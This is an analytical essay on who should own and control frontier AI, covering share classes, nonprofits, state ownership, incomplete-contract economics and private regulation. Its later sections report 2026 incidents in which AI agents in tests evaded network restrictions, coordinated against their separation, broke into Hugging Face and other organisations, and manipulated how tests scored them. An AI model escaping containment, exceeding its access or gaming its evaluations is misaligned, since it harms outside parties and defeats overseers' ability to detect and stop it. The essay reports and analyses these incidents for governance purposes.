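# Who should own and control frontier AI: companies, governments or public bodies

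## What do owning and controlling a frontier AI system mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few private companies, most of them American, build these systems. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google, whose parent company is Alphabet; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has bought his AI developer xAI. Critics have proposed many alternatives to this arrangement. Some would keep the companies private but legally bind them to a public purpose. Others would give the state a block of shares, or more power over the companies through contracts and security rules. The most far-reaching proposals are nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or full command of a private company, and building frontier AI in a government department or in a public institution with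 some independence from ministers.

All of these would change who owns frontier AI or who controls it, and those are different things.

### Income rights and control rights

The owner of a house normally has income rights, meaning a claim on the rent and the sale price. She also has residual control rights, meaning she decides any question that isn't settled by law or by a contract, such as a lease that covers rent and repairs.

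A company's founder can sell the rights to most of its income and still control it. Suppose the company has 1,000 shares, and 900 of them carry no vote. An investor buys those 900 and the founder keeps the other 100. When the company pays out $10 million, the investor receives $9 million. The founder receives $1 million but elects every director, so the investor has no vote on who oversees decisions such as whether to release a risky product.

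Real developers use more elaborate versions of this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed that October before selling shares to the public, describes Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, that carry full economic rights but no vote. It also describes shares that carry votes but no income. A single Class F share gives the founders' joint company 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and Class T stock gives a separate trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Public buyers get Class A shares, which carry income and one vote each. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the general votes, so someone who bought nine-tenths of that class would have about 45 percent and could still be outvoted on every general matter.

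The seven founders are on the other side of the same split, with a majority of the general votes but a much smaller share of the income. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, according to Financial Express's figures. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, report an offering price of $83 a share and a total value of about $1.5 trillion, which gives the founders roughly 9 percent of the company and its income.

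### What there is to control

Control over a frontier system covers at least six things, and different parties can hold them:

- Model weights, the numbers that a training run produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system.
- Computing power, meaning the chips and data centres for training and running models. Developers often rent it from other companies.
- Training decisions: how large a model to build, on what data, and which behaviour to reward.
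- Release, the decision to let people outside the company use a model.
- Permitted uses, which a developer sets through contracts and through what it trains the model to refuse.
- The power to stop: to halt a training run, withdraw a model or shut down software agents that are already at work.

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the last three at once, since it cannot call the copies back.

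In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the damage, with something to lose if they fail to act. Warning, auditing and recommending do not count as control. Their model is the poll before a rocket launch, when each station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. They call a stop that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact," and ask for proof that people can stop the system.

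The definition is useful because it includes detection and time as well as formal authority. The paper recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI had the legal right to stop its agents during those two months, but it could make little use of that right until somebody understood the problem.

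But control includes the power to direct a system as well as the power to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could stop the other magistrates but could not run anything themselves. Similarly, a safety committee with a veto can block a model but cannot choose what the company builds instead. Somebody who wanted to use a frontier system for their own ends would need the power to direct it, and a theory of who can say no largely leaves out that power.

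### The legal forms, and who can enforce them

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. The directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully. Shareholders, unlike the general public, can vote directors out or take them to court. The public has only the protection of the laws that bind every business.

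Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to the money they invest. Founders of technology companies often keep shares with ten or more votes each. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, writes that such shares let Alphabet's founders fund decade-long bets that paid off, but entrenched failure at many other companies.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn money but must spend it on its stated purpose, and in most cases the board chooses its own successors. With no owner to complain, enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware therefore had a say when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, reorganised its commercial arm in 2025. Delaware's attorney general, for example, secured advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance, according to the Delaware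 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both PBCs. The board decides how much weight each interest gets, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this balance, even when the company's conduct harms others. They must own at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic has acknowledged that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so.

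Both companies therefore add a special voting share, which carries defined powers, such as electing directors, out of proportion to its economic value. Any company can adopt such a share, and its effect depends entirely on who holds it. Anthropic's Class T stock protects a mission because it belongs to what the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls a "purpose trust", which the trustees must manage for an aim and not for the benefit of particular people. Anthropic's Class F share belongs to its seven founders and keeps them in charge.

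One of the two main forms of public ownership is a government agency under the executive's command, so a minister or president can give it orders and replace its head. The legislature can change its powers or cut its budget, and courts can strike down its unlawful acts. Secrecy weakens these checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect defence and intelligence systems to be the least likely to leave a public record and the most likely to cause irreversible harm, and they see the legislature's control of funding as the remedy. That control works only to the extent that legislators know what they are funding.

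A public body is also publicly owned, but a law sets its purpose and gives it some independence from the government of the day. Central bank governors, for example, usually serve fixed terms, so a president who dislikes a decision cannot simply dismiss them. Courts can hold a public body to its founding law, but the legislature can rewrite that law to reduce the body's independence.

### Who holds control in late 2026

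| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Management; the Foundation, through its safety committee |
| Anthropic | The trust, for a majority; shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes, for the rest | Management and the board; in one special case the trust as well |
| Google | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders hold high-vote shares | Management, under Alphabet's board |
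| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds high-vote shares | Management, under the board |
| SpaceX/xAI | Shareholders; Musk holds about 82% of votes | Management under Musk, and the board |

For Google, Meta and SpaceX, the last column gives the default rule of company law, which is that executives decide and directors can overrule them. The strength of that check depends on who picks the directors. Musk holds 82 percent of the votes at SpaceX, according to a Fortune figure cited in Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*, so no coalition of other shareholders could outvote him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's founders in the same tradition.

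The two entries that differ from the default need some caution. Not For Private Gain campaigned against the change, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) accepts that the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, described a weaker power to Fortune (2025), saying the committee could "request delays". He would not say whether it had ever held up a release. By the standard of *Who Can Say No?*, the veto remains unproven. The Foundation's independence is also limited. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the board of the for-profit company.

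According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a decision to go ahead with a model if the company justifies it partly by marginal risk, the danger the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. But it influences most releases indirectly, through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

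Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also companies, but the state can influence them without owning their shares. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes them as operating within an industrial and geopolitical project of the state.

### Is there a single centre of control?

Rosenbacke and colleagues say there is "no single centre of control" over frontier AI. Different organisations, often in different countries, build the models, supply the computing power, turn the models into products and use those products, and none of them controls every step. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The claim is still worth testing, because taking over one company would achieve little if control is already scattered, but if one party holds it,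 the public should worry about that party first.

The claim holds for the industry as a whole. The table lists five companies, each with a different set of controllers, and any of them can slow its own work but not the others'. The companies also rely on suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. No government can stop every developer either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a worldwide halt would require an "Off Switch", meaning technical, legal and institutional machinery that countries would first have to build.

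The claim is much weaker for a single model before its release. One company normally holds the weights, makes the training decisions and chooses the release date then, and at SpaceX one man can choose the board. At most laboratories, according to the paper itself, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything." Investors, customers and legislatures do have levers, as the paper says, but most of these take months to work, and a release can happen in a day.

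Companies often invest in competing AI developers without controlling them. Arroyo (2026), in *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election*, reports that Alphabet is the second-largest shareholder in SpaceX, whose Grok chatbot competes with Google's Gemini. Google also took part in the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Google therefore has a financial interest in three of the five developers in the table but can direct only one of them.

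Several developers each have fairly complete control over their own frontier AI systems, and no single centre controls them all. Anyone proposing to merge the developers into one national project would have to justify creating such a centre.

### Six standards for judging an arrangement

To be compared fairly, a company, a ministry and a public body should be judged by the same criteria, including competence and safety. Competence means being able to build and run frontier systems well, which includes hiring scarce engineers, buying chips and making decisions as fast as the technology requires. Safety depends on whether the people in charge would notice a dangerous system and hold it back, even when doing so has serious drawbacks. An arrangement can do well on competence and badly on safety.

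Accountability requires that someone outside can demand an explanation and that a bad explanation has consequences, two parts that Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly separate. Resistance to abuse of power is how hard it would be for one person or faction, inside the company or the state, to turn the system against rivals or the public. Accountability doesn't guarantee this resistance, since an official can be fully accountable to a president and still carry out that president's abuses.

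These standards conflict. Barnett and Scher rate a United States national project as low risk for misuse by outsiders, because the state would restrict access to the technology, but high risk for lasting authoritarian rule. They rate a lightly regulated private industry as high risk for misuse and medium risk for authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they show why a single "safety" score would hide the trade-off between these risks.

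How a company's gains are shared depends on who has rights to its income, and a state can acquire those rights without controlling the company. Kalash proposes small non-voting public stakes, with the returns going into a public wealth fund, and reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake. He also acknowledges that a government that profits from a company may be slower to investigate it. Sharing gains this way can therefore reduce accountability unless different institutions hold the shares and enforce the rules.

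Durability is the hardest of the six to judge in advance, since most arrangements look sound until someone has a strong reason to break them. That reason may come from investors, an election, a war or a rival's new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move abroad. A statute is harder to escape, but a new legislative majority can repeal it.

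## Why would it matter who owns AI if the state can regulate it?

A government that wants AI developers to be careful could leave them in private hands and regulate them. The economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1987 that a government can get the same results from a private producer as from a state-owned one in an idealised case, where it can write every outcome it cares about into an enforceable contract. Roughly, the government promises to pay whatever the output is worth to society, minus any harm, and then auctions the right to produce it. The payment gives the winner a reason to weigh costs and harms as society would, and competition between the bidders returns the expected profit to the treasury.

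*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) treats regulation as a contract that can be incomplete. Ownership of AI developers matters because the rules for them have gaps, and the owner decides what the developer does in cases the rules don't cover. If the rules covered every case, it would make no difference who owned the developers.

### Why the rules have gaps

Sometimes nobody foresaw the situation when the rule was written. At other times the people involved can see what happened but couldn't prove it to a court. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable, and an enforceable contract can't depend on them.

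Many AI safety measures avoid both problems. A law can require a developer to notify the state before a training run above a certain size, or to give outside testers thirty days with a model before its release. An inspector can check whether the developer complied with either rule.

Other decisions are much harder to specify in law. A law can require six weeks of testing, but it can't make testers look hard for failures that their employer would prefer not to find. Someone has to decide which behaviour to reward in training, and a choice that makes a product more pleasant to use may also make it less honest. Someone also has to judge a model's marginal risk, on which some of Anthropic's release decisions depend. Warning signs may seem minor when they appear, as the unauthorised traffic from OpenAI's agents did in May 2026, so a rule requiring developers to stop at the first sign of danger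 would be hard to apply.

If a law requires an AI developer to publish and follow a safety policy but lets the developer write it, the developer chooses its own rules. Prison standards have a similar weakness. The American Correctional Association publishes 463 of them, and Hart and colleagues found that they mostly require a prison to have written rules and usually leave the content of those rules open. The standard on force allows it only as a last resort, in cases such as "justifiable self-defense", and leaves guards to judge what is justifiable.

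The gaps can hurt companies too. A government can change the terms after a developer has spent billions on data centres, and a developer that expects this will invest less.

### How ownership changes what a manager does

Hart and colleagues built a model of what happens in the gaps. A government wants a service, such as a prison, and agrees a fixed price for a basic version. The manager can then work on two things that the contract leaves open. Cost-cutting effort, e, saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Improvement effort, i, adds quality worth β(i) after expenses. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money, so the total gain to society is

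c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

This total is largest when the last unit of each kind of effort brings in as much as it costs, so that c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where the prime means the rate of change as effort increases. At an AI developer, cost-cutting might mean shorter tests or cheaper security, and improvement might mean research that makes models more reliable.

A private manager owns the prison and needs nobody's permission to cut costs. Her price is fixed, so she keeps all of c(e), while the loss of quality falls on the government. For an improvement, however, she needs a new agreement, because the government won't pay extra for something it never ordered. The model has the two sides split the gain equally. She therefore maximises

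c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

She cuts costs too far, until c′(e) = 1, because she ignores b(e). She stops improving too soon, when ½β′(i) = 1, because she bears the whole cost of the effort but gets only half the benefit.

A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change. She can't profit from a saving without bargaining over the harm it does, so she has no reason to pursue savings that do more harm than good. But her rewards are smaller. Once she has had an idea, the government could replace her and still use part of it. The fraction of the gains that it would lose without her is λ, a number between 0 and 1. She bargains over that fraction and gets half of it, so she maximises

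(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Since λ/2 is at most one half, she does too little of everything. Costs are always lower under private ownership in this model, while quality can be higher or lower.

### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. Let c(e) = 8√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = ½, so that the public manager receives a quarter of the net gains. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. (The paper assumes that harm grows at a steady or rising rate. Using a square root for b as well departs from that assumption but keeps the arithmetic simple, and each manager still has a single best choice.)

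| | Best possible | Private owner | Public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy harm, b = 6√e** | | | |
| Cost-cutting effort | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| Improvement effort | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total surplus | 5 | −5 | 2.2 |
| **Mild harm, b = 2√e** | | | |
| Cost-cutting effort | 9 | 16 | 0.56 |
| Improvement effort | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total surplus | 13 | 11 | 5.7 |

The private owner puts the same effort into cutting costs whether the harm is heavy or mild, because she maximises 8√e − e, which leaves out the harm. She saves 32 and spends 16 units of effort. With heavy harm, she also destroys 24 in quality, for a net loss of 8, and her improvements add back only 3. With mild harm, she destroys only 8, and society comes out well ahead. The public manager does little cost-cutting in either case, which avoids serious damage when the harm is heavy but gives up worthwhile savings when it is mild.

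Public ownership becomes better than private ownership when the harm from cost-cutting, b, exceeds about 3.84√e, which is a little less than half of what the cost-cutting saves. If the government can't do without its manager (λ = 1), that threshold falls to about 2.67√e. Private ownership would be better even with heavy harm if the value of improvement, β, rose from 4√i to more than about 10.4√i.

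Suppose a regulator could ban the worst shortcuts and so reduce the harm, b, from 6√e to 2√e without reducing the savings. Private ownership would then be the better arrangement instead of the worse one. Real rules would also reduce the savings, but a state that regulates well still has less reason to own AI.

The evidence that private owners exploit such gaps is suggestive at best. Hart and colleagues cite a comparison by the state of Tennessee, in which a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months while two public ones reported 21 and 51. The state played this down because the prisons may have counted injuries differently. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract described the workers ESMOR should hire, but the company was able to employ former warehouse guards within its terms.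 When detainees rioted in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

ESMOR also broke the contract outright by failing to train its guards properly, and it told them not to share information with government officials on site. The immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the contract. So regulation can fail even when the rule is clear, and an AI regulator with inspectors inside a laboratory would face the same risk.

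### Is frontier AI more like a missile or an arsenal?

Hart and colleagues used their model to judge which services a government should contract out. They favour having private companies make weapons, because a government can specify and test how a weapon must perform, and because invention is very important. They would keep foreign policy inside government, because no contract could list in advance what a diplomat should do, and a government that had privatised its State Department would have to pay the contractor each time it changed policy.

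Nuclear weapons are an extreme example of why ownership matters. A company that owned the arsenal could withhold it in an emergency until the government paid, or even threaten the country with it. A general could try the same, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With a company, it would have to wait until the company clearly breached its contract, and by then it might be too late.

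States usually buy weapons from private makers and keep command of their use. Building frontier AI resembles designing weapons, in that invention matters and buyers can test much of what they get, while running a very capable system could resemble holding the arsenal. Separating these roles is harder with AI because the company that trains a model normally keeps the weights and runs the model for its customers. To take command, the state would have to take possession of the weights, which the company otherwise never needs to hand over.

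How far the arsenal comparison applies depends on how dangerous AI systems become and how quickly. Someone who accepts every step of the model can still favor company ownership if they expect AI to remain a valuable but ordinary commercial technology, or oppose it if they expect a system that could overpower a state.

### Nonprofits and buyers who cannot judge quality

As an alternative to state ownership, a society could forbid the people who control an organization from taking its profits. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, explains nonprofits as a protection for people who can't judge what they are paying for. A donor to Oxfam, for example, is in effect buying help for a stranger and has almost no way to check that it arrived. If Oxfam had shareholders, they could keep part of the money without the donor knowing. A nonprofit may not distribute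 its earnings to the people who control it, so its managers have less to gain from cheating donors. Legal scholars call this explanation the contract-failure theory.

Hansmann is much less confident about nonprofits that live on fees, such as most nonprofit hospitals. He finds little sign that they offer significantly better quality than for-profit rivals at similar prices, and he calls the ban on distributing profits "a rather blunt instrument". Other work is more critical. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* limits the theory to donors and argues that applying it to customers causes confusion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) notes that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can hardly judge the work. A legal article, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy.

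AI safety is closer to the Oxfam case than to the hospital. A customer can tell whether a chatbot writes good code, but not how thoroughly its developer looked for dangerous behaviour. Most of the people whom a disaster would hurt are not customers, so developers provide safety largely to strangers, which is the situation where the theory is strongest.

The difficulty with nonprofit ownership is raising money. Hansmann reports that nonprofits expand slowly when demand rises, partly because they can't sell shares. OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit, according to the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025). In 2019 it decided it needed billions and set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise them.

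A ban on distributing profits also does not restrain other motives. Hansmann thinks that nonprofit managers are often as inclined to build empires as anyone else, and that the nonprofit form does very little to check them. That matters in AI, where many people want to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People can want to be first even if they would receive no share of the profits.

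Even so, Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, who both helped develop the theory of when ownership matters, signed that letter, which opposed OpenAI's plan to move control from its nonprofit to a for-profit company. Hart called the change "dangerous", according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Their position fits the theory. If the important decisions are the ones that rules and contracts don't cover, a larger share of the profits can't make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. Their signatures don't prove, however, that the nonprofit was a good guardian.

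### Where AI departs from the model

In the basic model, the government is the only customer, whereas AI developers sell to millions of people and businesses. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that competition can change their result. When customers can judge quality and easily switch suppliers, a private supplier loses money on every harmful shortcut and earns the full value of every improvement, so private ownership gives the best possible outcome. For anything that users can see, such as speed or accuracy, this is a strong argument for leaving AI to companies.

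The model's result does not carry over to harms that fall on outsiders. No customer pays extra because an AI system is less likely to help somebody else attack a power grid. The developer's share of the benefit from preventing such harms may be close to zero, rather than the half that the model assumes, unless the law or the developer's reputation makes up the difference.

Competition can make matters worse. OpenAI's Charter, which *Not for Private Gain* quotes, warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In the mild-harm example, suppose that finishing sooner also lets a company take business from a rival, which is worth 4√e to the company and nothing to society as a whole. The private owner now maximises 12√e − e and raises her cost-cutting effort from 16 to 36. Total surplus falls from 11 to 3, below the 5.7 under public ownership, although each shortcut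 is no more harmful than before. Public ownership would not necessarily solve this, because governments can also race each other.

The model also leaves out the worst disasters. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a shortcut never exceeds the money it saves, though they note that the opposite case is easy to analyse. If b were 10√e in the example, the private owner would still choose an effort of 16, and the surplus would be −21. The public manager would cut no costs, and the surplus would be about 1.8. Hart and colleagues also assume that nobody runs out of money. A company can't pay for harm greater than everything it owns, so the threat of damages would be too weak to deter a catastrophe even if a court could verify every fact.

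However, the model is probably too favourable to public ownership, because it assumes that the government can see what the manager is doing. A minister who owned a laboratory would have the right to inspect everything in it, but might understand less than the engineers who misread the traffic in May. A formal right to decide also doesn't guarantee control over people the owner can't replace. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce with restoring Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive after the nonprofit board had fired him. A government that depended on the same few hundred researchers could be in the same position as the board. Whether state-owned firms do better or worse in practice is a separate, empirical question.

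The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the government means well. Hart and colleagues relax it by considering two common vices, corruption and patronage. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a company will pay a bribe for a long contract with dependable profits, while a prison warden who could be dismissed at any time would pay nothing for the job. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will privatise too little. Similarly, a government could give friendly AI companies cheap deals, or run a national laboratory mainly to employ people in politically important districts.

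Neither vice covers a government that wants the technology in order to hold on to power. In the model, public ownership helps because every change needs the government's approval, but a ruler who meant to use AI against opponents would want that same authority. A government may also be loyal to its own citizens and ignore harm to people abroad, much as the private owner ignores b(e). The model also includes nobody who can remove a government the way a government can dismiss a suspect general, so voters, courts and legislatures have to do that from outside the model.

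## What is the case for private companies, and how have they behaved?

The case for private AI development rests on the idea that a company that goes wrong has competitors, while a government that has taken over the whole field has none. It doesn't require companies to be wiser than governments. Adam Thierer argued this in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. He opposes partial state ownership for the same reasons he opposes outright nationalization.

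### The argument for private development

Companies can raise money on a scale that few legislatures would approve. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Congress has underfunded even work that both parties support, such as enforcing export controls on AI chips. The bureau responsible ran on outdated computer systems. Ball also says that government's fixed pay scales and slow hiring can put engineers off, but he grants that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able staff anyway.

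Thierer's main concern is innovation. He describes markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and firms would learn to please officials. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set the routes and prices of American airlines. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to help fix the board, concluded that it served the airlines so thoroughly that the government should abolish it.

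Competition also lets someone who distrusts one chatbot's answers on politics use another. Thierer fears that state ownership would put all chatbots under the same pressure. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and Thierer expects officials with a similar stake in an AI company to interfere with its models' answers. His other example is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage, but the government doesn't own those broadcasters. The danger comes from officials' discretion over a company, which they can have with or without owning it.

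Another argument, which Thierer doesn't make, is that the people who build AI should be separate from the people who command armies. A president who wanted to use a frontier system against opponents would need a private developer's cooperation, and the developer could refuse, go to court or tell the public. A government laboratory would remove that obstacle. The separation is only partial, because armed forces can buy AI systems and a state can put a company under heavy pressure, but it means more people would have to go along with an abuse.

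Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also opposes state ownership. Asked on 16 September whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he answered "I hope not," BOL News reported. He would let companies release their products and have the government enforce existing law when something goes wrong, and he suggested that companies could pause voluntarily while they study a risk. He also warned against giving a small group of AI executives too much power, which is hard to reconcile with letting them decide whether to pause.

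### How private governance would work

Ball wants oversight before harm occurs, but not from a single government agency. He argues that one regulator would give every threatened profession one place to lobby. Lawyers or doctors could press for a rule that a licensed human must review whatever an AI system produces, for example. He also thinks regulators will need advanced AI to oversee AI, and government agencies adopt new technology slowly. He would therefore have private regulators compete, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work as follows:

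1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. Applicants must show technical and legal skill and independence from the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes its own standards for safety and security. Developers may join one or stay out.
3. The regulator audits each member once a year and certifies those that meet its standards.
4. A certified developer gets immunity from tort claims, meaning private lawsuits for damages, when the harm comes from customers misusing its models.
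5. The developer loses that immunity if it breaks the standards, or if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
6. The commission audits the private regulators as well, and can take away the licence of one that ignores violations. Every developer under that regulator then loses its immunity.

The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If a careless company causes a disaster, careful companies with the same regulator also lose their protection from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to choose a stricter one. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It would be weakest if most of the big developers chose the same regulator, because the commission would have to remove protection from all of them at once and might be unwilling to do so.

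In exchange, victims of misuse give up their right to sue a certified developer. Ball thinks they lose less than it seems, because people swindled over the phone can't sue the phone company either, and only about half of what courts award in tort cases reaches the victims. He is open to a narrower deal, in which the immunity ends above, say, $500 million of property damage, or courts merely presume that a certified developer took reasonable care.

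The immunity never covers harm done by a developer's own model during testing. In 2025, Ball imagined an OpenAI model escaping a secure test and defrauding strangers, and wrote that few people would dispute the company's liability. A similar incident happened in 2026.

### Harm to outsiders

A developer that tests a dangerous capability gains knowledge and perhaps a better product, while some of the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to the test. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although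 OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were trying to manipulate how the test scored them. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the logs were enormous and missed some of the activity, and that METR used AI agents to help read them.

The damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected to such tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* nevertheless calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified. OpenAI first treated it as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

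There were many smaller cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. California alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI had become much better at detecting such activity since the spring but was still slow to stop the system.

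Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July the company disclosed three intrusions from tests going back to April. One of its models published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

There is much less evidence about Google and Meta. An OpenAI spokesman, responding to California's lawsuit, said that "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He was defending his employer, and he gave no dates or numbers for other companies. A short public record doesn't show that a company's models behave better, since the company may have looked less hard for problems or published less.

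### Secrecy

When a model misbehaves inside a company, the company usually learns of it first and decides who else will know. Disclosure may bring lawsuits and worry customers, and a company that stays silent risks little as long as nobody else can see the logs. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested the allegation, and these incidents weren't necessarily all successful attacks.

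Companies also fail to disclose problems they haven't understood. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face made the July attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's delay looks like ignorance, but its silence about an earlier incident in May is harder to excuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises the same report as saying that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the test run. OpenAI did not tell outsiders, who might have recognised the danger that its engineers missed.

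### Racing and broken promises

A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, but the public gets only part of the benefit because a rival may build an equally dangerous system a few months later. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

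This pressure also weakens companies' promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

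A reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. But in a close race, when a promise to pause matters most, the new policy releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, the exception could apply almost all the time.

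Anthropic still kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. The company's restraint therefore continued after the February change, but as a choice rather than an obligation. A later chief executive, or the current one in a worse year, could abandon it without breaking any promise.

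Anthropic's broader strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible, so that companies competing with it for staff and customers will copy them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to produce it, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

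### The pauses of 2026

The companies did slow down several times during the year:

| When | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Its own judgment that the model was too powerful |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
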